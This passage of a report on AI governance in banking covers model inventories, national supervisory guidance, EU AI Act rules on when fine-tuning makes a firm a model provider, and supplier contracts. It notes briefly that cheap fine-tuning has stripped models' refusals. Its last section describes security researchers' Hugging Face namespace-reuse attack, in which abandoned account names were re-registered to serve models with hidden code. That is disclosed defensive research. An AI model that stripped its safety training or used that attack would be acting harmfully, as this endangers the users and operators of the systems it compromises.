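| US, OCC framework | Since November 2026, as a guide for examiners | Systems and their permitted uses, linked to ownership and provenance | Executives and use-case owners | Record their provenance and adapt the testing | Yes, but only through suggestions |
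| Singapore, MAS guidelines | In stages, October 2027 to October 2028 | Use cases, systems or models (2025 draft) | The board and senior management, with clear accountabilities | The firm is accountable for them | Yes |
| UK, SS1/23 | Since May 2024, for certain banks | Models, including those with qualitative outputs | A senior manager for the framework, and model owners | Hold them to the bank's own validation standards | Probably |
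| Canada, E-23 | From May 2027 | Models, including AI | Model owners | Same framework as for in-house models | Probably |

An international bank that used the assistant in all four countries would find it simplest to keep one inventory that meets the strictest expectations and marks which entries each supervisor covers. A US bank with no foreign business has less reason to do that.

### Did the old unit fail?

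Some people read the American exclusion as supervisors conceding that a list of models doesn't work for generative AI. Others read it as a pause, with the principles behind the inventory still applying.

There are good reasons to favour the first reading. The agencies were revising their guidance after fifteen years of experience, and they said they had considered advances in modelling. If a few adjustments could have made the old approach work for language models, this was the obvious time to make them. Instead, the agencies tightened a definition that already fitted letter-writing software badly, then excluded that whole category of software. When the OCC addressed the subject again in November, it started from permitted uses and possible consequences.

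*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes the 2011 guidance as made for deterministic statistical models and contends that applying it rigidly to large language models created uncertainty that slowed careful use. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Banks have an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint about the old guidance is plausible. A validator can compare a scorecard's predictions with later defaults, but no later event shows in the same way whether a letter written by a language model was good, so the last validation date recorded for that model may mean very little.

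The agencies' stated reason offers some support for the view that this is only a pause. They called generative AI novel and rapidly evolving, but did not say that model risk management was unsuitable for it. They told banks to use their existing risk management in the meantime and promised to request information. The OCC's framework then brought back much of the old system, including references to a complete inventory, accountable owners, independent challenge and a new review after material changes. British and Canadian supervisors have meanwhile brought AI under ordinary model rules, which suggests that not everyone in the field thinks those rules have failed.

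The fact that the rules cover language models doesn't show that they work in practice. In the 2026 survey of UK financial firms, firms most often reported difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendor models. The Canadian guideline is not yet in effect, so there is no experience to judge it by.

The exclusion is also weaker evidence of failure because the agencies loosened their rules for ordinary models at the same time. They dropped the annual review and the detailed inventory instructions even for credit scorecards, which suit an inventory very well. The simplest explanation is that the agencies wanted to give banks more discretion. That could also explain much of the exclusion, whatever the agencies thought about how to list a language model.

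The American Banker opinion argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. It also doubts that calling something guidance makes it optional. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. According to the opinion, examiners will keep asking about generative AI, and banks will have to guess what a good answer looks like.

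The OCC's November framework reduces the guesswork but leaves a gap. Before April, a US bank that was unsure about the complaints assistant had a reason to put it in the model inventory as a precaution. Now the bank can leave it out and still follow the guidance exactly. This does no harm if another department keeps a list of AI uses, but if each team assumes the other has listed the assistant, nobody will retest it when the vendor changes the base model.

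Wrongly removing the assistant from the inventory is a worse mistake than keeping it there unnecessarily. A bank that removes it may not find out that it is misquoting fees until customers complain, whereas keeping it means completing some fields that don't fit and perhaps arguing about what "validated" means. Until the agencies say more, it is safer to list the assistant somewhere, with one person responsible for it.

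The evidence better supports the first reading of what an inventory entry should describe. The British and Canadian supervisors still call the entry a model, but only by extending the word to software that produces no estimate. In its draft, MAS let firms list uses or systems instead, and the OCC now suggests recording what a system is allowed to do. All four supervisors have kept the inventory, but none has gone back to the 2011 definition of a model, as something that produces numbers, for governing generative AI.

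## When does changing a model make a company its provider under EU law?

Bank supervisors can hold a bank responsible for the models it uses, but they have little authority over the companies that trained and adapted them. The EU has authority over those companies through the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. If a second company fine-tunes the model, the result could still be the first company's model or a new one with a new provider. Which of these is true affects the inventory's third assumption, that one party owns a model.

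The Act has separate rules for AI systems. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The complaints vendor may therefore have duties for its finished assistant even if it has none for the model inside it.

### From a recital to a threshold

The recitals, numbered paragraphs at the front of the EU AI Act, explain its purpose. In recital 97, lawmakers wrote that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but they did not specify how much modification makes a model new.

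Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the EU law's article on how companies become providers covers changes to high-risk systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A lawyer could conclude from this that a company that fine-tunes a model has no duties as a model provider. Hacker and Holweg think this reading is possible but weak, partly because the original developer often cannot know what others have done to its model.

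Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality means the range of tasks the model can do competently. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to that group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

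Significance is hard to judge directly, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion" based on training compute, the number of operations used in training. It expects a change to be significant if the modifier used more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, because the Commission begins to regard a model that generates language as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ operations.

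### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training, and they count again each time the developer repeats the data. Suppose the complaints vendor's base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and that the vendor then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 million tokens.

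| Training | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| The vendor's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| The one-third line | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |

The vendor used about 7 millionths as much compute as the developer. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 50,000 times as much text. Even 100 million tokens is a lot for a company with several thousand old complaints. Training three times on 5,000 complaints and their replies, averaging 1,000 tokens a pair, would use 15 million tokens, or one millionth of the developer's total. Training an adapter would usually take even less compute.

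A company that fine-tunes all of a model's weights becomes its provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The model's size doesn't matter, because the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison of training compute.

If the vendor could neither find out nor estimate how much compute the developer used, it would become a provider at a third of 10²³ operations, or after about 700 billion tokens. That is roughly a seventh of the cutoff based on the developer's actual compute. The substitute cutoff is stricter than the actual one for any model above the Commission's thresholds, so a company modifying a model on this scale has good reason to ask the developer for its compute figure. It can also estimate the figure, since the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%.

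### What a new provider has to do

A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to document the model for regulators, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to do these things only for its modification. It could add a description of its changes and new data to the developer's existing documents. The original developer keeps its duties, so both companies may have to comply, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

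The burden is much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

### How the April draft differed

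The Commission had consulted on a stricter version three months earlier, in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that suggests a model is general-purpose | More than 10²² operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| Line for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | About 3 × 10²¹ operations, whatever the model | A third of the original's compute |
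| Line for modifying a model with systemic risk | About 3 × 10²⁴ operations | A third of the original's compute |
| Modification that takes an ordinary model's total past 10²⁵ | Modifier becomes provider of a model with systemic risk | No separate test |
| Large amounts of later training by the original provider | Could create a distinct model | Always the same model |

Under the draft, the complaints vendor would have reached the threshold after about 69 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion now. Even 69 billion is far more than it would use. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the draft, concluded that no publicly available modified model met even the lower threshold.

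The fixed threshold treated large and small models differently. If two companies each trained on the same 20 billion tokens, one starting from a model with 8 billion parameters and the other from one with 70 billion, only the second would have crossed the threshold. The Commission made the final threshold relative to avoid this.

But the relative threshold also creates a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk under the draft. Under the final guidelines, it falls below the indicative threshold because it added only 22% of the original compute, although the Commission could still find the change significant.

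The last row of the table matters most for an inventory. The European Commission now treats everything the original provider does to a model after the main training run starts, both before and after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It reasoned that techniques such as merging and compression make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The threshold for a new model applies only to downstream companies, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

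The same training can therefore have different legal results depending on who does it. If the vendor trained its base model on another 6 trillion tokens, it would probably become the provider of a new model, whereas the developer would still have the old model after the same training and would have to update its documentation. A bank cannot assume that a model is unchanged just because EU law regards it as the same.

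It isn't always obvious who modified a model, either. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service but keep the weights themselves. The Commission wrote in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. The complaints vendor downloaded its base model, so the fine-tuning is clearly its own. If a competitor fine-tuned a hosted model on the same letters, the developer hosting it might count as the one who modified it.

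### Merging and distillation

The one-third test suits further training, where compute and data rise together, but it is harder to apply to a merge. Averaging the weights of two models with 8 billion parameters each takes around 16 billion operations, far fewer than even the smallest fine-tuning run. If only those operations count, almost no merge would make a company a new provider.

The Commission's annex suggests a different way of counting. When developers estimate a merged model's cumulative compute, which is used to judge systemic risk, they must include the compute used to train the models they combined. If the same approach applies to the one-third test, adding a second parent that took as much compute to train as the first would add 100%, three times the limit. But many merges combine two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so this method could count the base model's training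 twice. The Commission doesn't explain how a company that merges models should apply the test.

A company distils a model by training a second, usually smaller one to imitate its answers. The second model can acquire much of the first one's ability, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train the first. If the second model already existed, the company has modified it, and the Commission compares the compute used for the modification with the compute originally used to train the second model. If the company trains the second model from scratch, it becomes the provider, like any other developer, if the model is general-purpose and the company puts it on the market.

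Hacker and Holweg warn that distillation could soon make high compute thresholds obsolete. They propose that a model distilled from one above a threshold should be presumed to have inherited its capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise. They were discussing which models count as general-purpose, but the same reasoning would apply to modification. The presumption would require companies to disclose which models they distilled from, and public records on Hugging Face suggest that many would not do so voluntarily.

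### Is compute a good measure of change?

A compute test can miss large changes to a model that take little training. The fine-tuning runs that weakened models' refusals in the earlier experiments used far less than a third of the compute used to train the original models.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the law must cover at least some modifiers. Otherwise, if a company fine-tuned an advanced model on hate speech, nobody would have to assess the risks of the more dangerous version. But a collection of hateful posts is tiny compared with the text used to train an advanced model, so a strict one-third test would leave almost the same gap. They instead propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that the modification introduces or makes worse.

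In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It explained in the April draft that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, were still too immature to support reliable legal criteria. It also wanted a measure that companies could easily check, because so many of them have to work out whether the rules apply. The complaints vendor can do the calculation in a minute, before it starts training. A test of behaviour would require choosing the questions, the grader and the pass mark, and those choices could change the result.

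The European Commission also set the threshold high on purpose. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, it said that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. A count by the research group Epoch AI shows what a lower threshold might involve. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations in 2025, and another 126 that might be. If every fine-tuned version on Hugging Face had its own provider, regulators would probably receive far more documents than they had time to read.

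This is a reasonable defence of using compute to decide who has to write documentation. Compute would be a much worse way to decide which models need testing. A bank that skipped its tests because its vendor had not legally created a new model would be using the compute threshold for a purpose the Commission did not intend.

Hacker and Holweg's test would catch more of the dangerous changes, but it would give small companies less certainty. One compromise would be to keep the compute threshold for most modifiers and add a short list of changes that always need a closer look, such as removing a model's refusals. The guidelines leave some room for this, because the underlying question is whether the change is significant. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that factors other than compute could make a change significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations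 for general purpose AI models* (2025), on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, likewise describes a case-by-case assessment.

The Commission's questions and answers are less open, describing the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those in which a modification uses more than one third of the original compute. A company that removed a model's safety training with very little compute could cite that sentence in its defence. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

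Orrick also points out that the guidelines don't say whether a company must add up modifications it makes over time. The complaints vendor would have to repeat its 100-million-token fine-tuning every week for about 960 years to reach the compute threshold. The cumulative effect on behaviour matters much more, because each round could change how the assistant answers. It is also unclear whether a company that adapts an already modified model should compare its compute with the original developer's or with that of the version it received.

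### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

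Three weeks later, on 24 August, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office still seems to prefer persuasion. In official answers described in CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it expects its technical discussions with companies to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers for cases where discussion fails. Under the same answers, when a company modifies another company's model, the shift in duties depends on how much it changed the model and how much control it has over the resulting system.

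The July 2025 guidelines appear to remain the Commission's current position, and no public decision seems to have applied the one-third test to a downstream modifier yet. The Commission expects more companies to meet the test as they use more compute for modifications, and has said it may revise its approach.

### Who owns the modified model?

In the case of the complaints assistant, the vendor does not become a model provider by fine-tuning on a few thousand letters. The developer remains the provider of the base model, but it never saw the vendor's version and cannot change it. The model rules therefore don't require anyone to document what the fine-tuning did.

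| What happens to the 8-billion-parameter model | Compute added | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the instructions or documents | None | The developer |
| The vendor fine-tunes on 100 million tokens | 0.0007% | The developer, for the base model |
| The vendor trains on 6 trillion more tokens | 40% | The developer for the original; probably the vendor for the modification |
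| The developer trains on 6 trillion more tokens | 40% | The developer, of the same model |
| The vendor merges it with another model | Depends on what counts | Unclear |

The vendor could become a provider more easily by a route that involves no training. If a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out use of its model there, and the vendor builds the model into a product for EU customers, the European Commission regards the vendor as the model's provider. The vendor would then presumably have to document a base model whose training it knows little about. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model should count as its provider. If they are right, a bank that called its assistant "OurBankGPT" could take on duties that it could have avoided by using a made-up name.

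A bank that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff may still fall under the rules. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, and answering customers' complaints could well qualify. In practice, the one-third threshold would protect the bank just as it protects the vendor.

The third assumption therefore does not hold for a model that several companies have shaped. If a company's changes fall below the threshold for becoming a provider, the only legal provider is the original one, which does not control the modified version; above the threshold, there are usually two providers, each with duties for its own part. The modifier has to assess the modified model as a whole only when the original model has systemic risk.

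A bank can still name one person responsible for how it uses the assistant, as the OCC suggests, but more than one company may be responsible outside the bank. Its inventory entry needs separate fields for the legal provider of the base model, the company that last changed the weights and the person responsible within the bank. For the complaints assistant, those would be the developer, the vendor and the head of complaints.

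## Who answers for a product built on someone else's model, and what must they be told?

The complaints vendor's fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold for model providers, but the vendor still has to follow the AI Act's rules for finished systems. The provider of a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system professionally, under its own authority.

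For the complaints assistant, the developer is the provider of the base model, the vendor is the provider of the system and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name, the bank would probably be the system's provider. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses finer categories: foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The vendor is both a fine-tuner and an integrator. The think tank CERRE argues in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. The host that compresses the vendor's weights, for example, is neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant.

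Most of the Act's duties for systems concern "high-risk" ones, which include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Answering complaints is not on the list, so the vendor has only lighter duties. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to put machine-readable marks in the content it generates (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026). Complaints staff already know that they are using AI, and customers deal only with the staff. The duty to tell people would matter if the bank let the assistant answer customers directly.

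### How a bank can become the provider

Article 25 of the Act sets out when someone else takes over as the provider of a high-risk system. In the amended text, which is available on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a bank becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
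3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A bank that puts its brand on a credit-scoring system it bought can agree with the vendor that the vendor will remain responsible for the provider's obligations. Article 25 mentions such agreements only for rebranding.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when checking the system against the law, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The amount of computing power used for the modification does not matter. A vendor that planned from the start to fine-tune its credit system every quarter might do so without legal consequence, but a bank could become the provider if it fine-tuned the same system on a few thousand of its own loans. The Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification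 and on duties along the supply chain in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### The same product, used for lending

Suppose the bank's lending department gives the assistant customers' letters and account histories and asks it to score from 0 to 100 how likely each customer is to repay a loan. The only technical change is a new set of instructions, and the model's weights stay the same. But under the amended Act the bank would become the provider, because it had changed the system's purpose to assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use.

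The bank could look for an exemption. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the law firm William Fry, describes one for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. Tidying the wording of a loan officer's finished report might qualify, but scoring applicants almost certainly would not, because the Act denies the exemption to systems that profile people.

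The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not anyone is using it that way yet (Open Legal Blog Archive, *High risk AI system guidance published*, 2026). The "purpose" field in the bank's inventory could therefore be evidence of who the provider is. The position is less clear if one loan officer pastes an application into the assistant without permission. That looks more like misuse than a new purpose, but the bank would find this harder to argue if managers knew and let it continue.

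The table compares the complaints assistant with two ways of using the same technology for credit.

| | Complaints assistant | Vendor sells a credit version | Bank repurposes the assistant for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the base model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Provider of the system | Vendor | Vendor | Bank |
| Deployer | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Who must test, document and register it as high-risk | Nobody | Vendor | Bank |
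| Who oversees its daily use | Bank, under its own policies | Bank, by law | Bank, by law |
| Who must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights | Nobody | Bank | Bank |

When the bank becomes the provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else. Under the rules for models, however, two companies can each be responsible for part of the same model. The third assumption, that one party owns a model, therefore holds better for high-risk systems than for the models inside them.

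The new provider may know very little about the system, so Article 25 requires the original provider, the vendor, to help. Amendments in July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. However, the vendor doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor that sells a letter-writing product has good reason to put that restriction in its terms, and it is fair protection for a company that never meant to sell a credit model. But a bank that ignored the restriction would have all the provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help under this rule.

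### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so no bank can yet become a provider in any of the three ways.

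Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that started scoring loan applicants with the assistant in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply if it started in January 2028. The exemption might not last long, because a supplier can withdraw a base model within two months of releasing it, and replacing the model would probably count as a significant design change. To show that it was still exempt, the bank would need an inventory that recorded when it first used the system and every design change since.

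Under the amendments, the AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. When unrelated companies provide the model and the system, as with the complaints assistant, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the system. For a bank's credit system, the national authority will normally be the bank's financial supervisor.

### The EU's public inventory

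The EU is also setting up its own inventory, a database of high-risk systems that the Commission runs with the member states. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*, it covers systems for the uses in Annex III and systems whose providers have claimed an exemption. Most of it will be open to the public.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what a provider has to submit for each system's entry in the database, including its trade name, its intended purpose, a concise description of its inputs and how it works, its status, the countries where it is available and the instructions for use. The list does not include the base model or its version. If researchers found a serious flaw in a widely used base model, a regulator could not search the database for the products built on it. A bank that fills in the provenance field the OCC suggests would have a more useful record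 of its own products.

The database will not show which banks use a system either. The provider has to register it, but a deployer registers only if it is a public body or acts for one, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A private bank that buys a credit product from a vendor will therefore not appear, though it will appear as a provider if it repurposes the complaints assistant and takes on that role.

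The duty to register took effect formally on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But few providers have much reason to register before December 2027, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until then, and an entry needs a declaration that the system meets requirements that are not yet in force.

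### What the developer must tell the vendor

The fourth assumption behind an inventory is that a validator can examine the model. Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has to give companies that build systems on it documentation that helps them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties. It must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size, architecture, input and output formats and licence. It must also describe the kinds of data the developer used, where they came from and how the developer selected them, but the minimum list does not include test results.

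The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that model developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, includes a standard documentation form. The form marks which answers are for regulators and which are for companies that build systems on the model. Developers that sign this part of the code also agree to give those companies further information they need on request, normally within 14 days. A company building on a model can therefore learn more by asking precise questions than by relying on the form alone.

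For the most advanced models, the code also covers who is responsible inside the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities a developer must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Ownership and assurance resemble the roles of model owner and validator at a bank. But the developer's risk owner is responsible for large-scale dangers from the model and has no duty to check whether it quotes a bank's fees correctly.

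Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the Article 53 documentation unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must license the model so that people can use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The complaints vendor downloaded an open-weight model, so it may have no right to anything beyond what the developer chose to publish. But a validator might reasonably prefer the weights to the documentation, because the vendor's engineers can run the model, calculate its hash and inspect its internal activity, which customers of a closed model usually cannot do.

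### What suppliers owe the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25(4) gives stronger rights, but only to providers of high-risk systems. A provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide and made breaches of the rule punishable by fines.

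The rule exempts people who publish free and open-source tools, but not those who publish general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a developer that gives its weights away to have a written agreement with the provider of every high-risk system that uses them, even though the developer does not know who has downloaded them. The developer could reply that publishing a file does not make it anyone's supplier. The AI Office's guidelines will need to settle this, because the same developer may owe no documentation under Article 53. The office can also publish voluntary template contract terms, but the paragraph that allows this lists tools, services, components and processes, not models.

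The table shows what a validator could get under these rules. The third column applies if the base model is closed. The fourth applies if the bank has become the provider of the credit version and the vendor has not ruled out high-risk use.

| What the validator needs | Who knows it | Must the developer tell the vendor? | Could the bank get it for the credit version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Developer and vendor | Yes | Yes |
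| Intended tasks and known limits | Developer, and the vendor for its own version | Yes, for the base model | Yes |
| Training data for the base model | Developer | Its type, origin and selection | Probably only what the vendor received |
| Test results | Whoever ran the tests | Not on the minimum list | Yes, if needed to show compliance |
| Letters used for fine-tuning | Vendor | Does not apply | Perhaps, but the vendor may claim trade secrecy |
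| Compression and serving settings | Host | No, if another company is the host | If a written agreement covers the host |
| Access for testing | Vendor | Does not apply | Yes |
| Advance notice of changes | Developer, host and vendor | Updated documents, but no fixed notice period | If a written agreement includes it |

The Act gives the bank no right to any of these for the complaints assistant itself. Article 53 documentation goes to the vendor, which does not have to pass it on, and Article 25 covers only high-risk systems. The rules therefore give the bank the best access to information when it has taken on the most legal responsibility. A bank that only wants to know what it is buying has to rely on its contract and what companies publish.

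### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the most systematic evidence of what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they made public about their main models and how they built them. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. The other twelve companies averaged about 36.

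The fall does not prove that developers have become more secretive, because the researchers changed their criteria for the first time since 2023, making several stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The low average is more informative than the change. The researchers conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, since the industry as a whole has little incentive either way (Stanford University, 2025).

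Some of the variation may come from how willing companies were to take part. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. The scored models, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, are now old, so the scores are better evidence of companies' habits than of what a bank would find in today's documents.

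The index measures public disclosure, and a developer may tell a paying customer much more in confidence. Most of the EU's documentation duties had applied for only four months when the index appeared. Later editions may show whether the law changes what companies publish, although much of the documentation goes privately to regulators and system builders. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. If a bank's vendor can choose between base models, the bank can reasonably ask the vendor to count disclosure in a model's favour.

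### What a contract can add

Contracts can allocate some of the responsibilities that the law leaves uncertain, and Orrick advises model providers and their licensees to use them this way. Three kinds of contract term matter most for an inventory.

The first is notice of changes. The two weeks that Microsoft promises as a minimum may be too short. If the bank wants to compare 3,000 letters before and after a change, and a reviewer needs five minutes to mark each new letter, the marking will take 250 hours, which is more than three people working full-time can do in two weeks. The bank could negotiate a longer period, mark fewer letters or have software check most of them, but it should decide this before signing. The term should also cover changes to the adapter, the instructions, the host and the compression, because these can alter the letters as much as a new model version can.

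Audit rights let the bank inspect a supplier's records or premises. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required these rights in banks' contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions. An audit of the vendor would show which tests it ran, what data it used for fine-tuning and how it chose its host. The audit would not cover the developer of a downloaded model, because the developer has no contract with either company. For most purposes, the bank would learn more from the right to test the live product at any time and to receive the hash of the weights in use.

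Limits on liability determine who pays when something goes wrong. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe at the fees for a set period, often a year. Suppose the bank pays €120,000 a year for the assistant, which misquotes a fee to 40,000 customers. If correcting each case costs €25, the bank loses €1 million and, under a one-year cap, can recover at most 12% of it from the vendor. It can probably recover nothing from the developer, because open-source licences usually disclaim all liability. A higher cap would give the vendor more reason to test its updates, but the vendor would charge for the extra risk.

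A contract can make the vendor pay, but it cannot usually make the vendor answer to the bank's supervisor.

### Shared responsibility

AI suppliers often describe the answer as "shared responsibility". *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), by Google Cloud and the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, asked regulators to set expectations for how banks and their suppliers divide the work of documenting, testing and monitoring a supplier's model. It argued that generative AI is not inherently high-risk and that the risk depends on the use. It also asked regulators to give weight to tests of a model's results and to "grounding" (tying its answers to supplied documents), alongside efforts to explain how the model works.

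Google sells AI models and computing to banks, so it gains if regulators make banks more comfortable buying them. It also gains if banks test results themselves and ask for less information about how Google built the model. A bank should expect a supplier to prefer leaving the expensive work to its customers.

Much of the argument is still right. The developer cannot test the assistant on the bank's fee schedule, and the bank cannot remove a flaw from the base model's training data. The experiments on fine-tuning and wrappers also support testing the finished product. Neither party should do all the work, because the bank knows the least about the model and the developer may not know about the bank.

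Every company can do its share and still leave a gap. Suppose the host switches to a more compressed version of the weights, and the assistant starts to miss deadlines mentioned in long letters. The developer documented the original weights correctly, the vendor tested its fine-tuned version before release, and the bank tested the product when it bought it, but nobody was responsible for noticing the host's change.

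The bank can close this gap by giving each task to one named party and making whoever chose a supplier responsible for that supplier's changes. The vendor chose the host, so it should report changes in compression and rerun its tests, even though it does not control the host's machines. It also chose the base model, so it should watch for the developer's warnings. The bank chose the vendor, and the head of complaints is responsible for what reaches customers. If the vendor will not take responsibility for its host, the bank should name one of its own staff in that line of the inventory and include that person's time in the product's price.

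## What do supply-chain incidents show?

Changes by upstream companies have caused real problems, though the host whose compressed weights missed deadlines was an invented example. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 went wrong in different ways, and each is documented in a first-hand account from a company, researcher or court. In each case, an inventory entry might have helped the customer catch the problem or respond to it, or might have made no difference.

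### A model name that a stranger could take over

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its author's account name and the model's name, and software often downloads the model using only this address. If an author deletes their account, anyone can register the account name again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could then put a different model at the old address.

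If an author deletes their account, downloads of their models fail until someone else registers the name, so customers have a chance to notice. The danger is harder to see when one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and downloads keep working. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the stranger's model.

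Google and Microsoft offered models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. Researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing hidden code, and deployed them through each company's service. The code gave them access to the machine running the model. They later removed the code and reported no real victims. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim. They warned Google in February 2025, and it now checks daily for models whose authors no longer have accounts.

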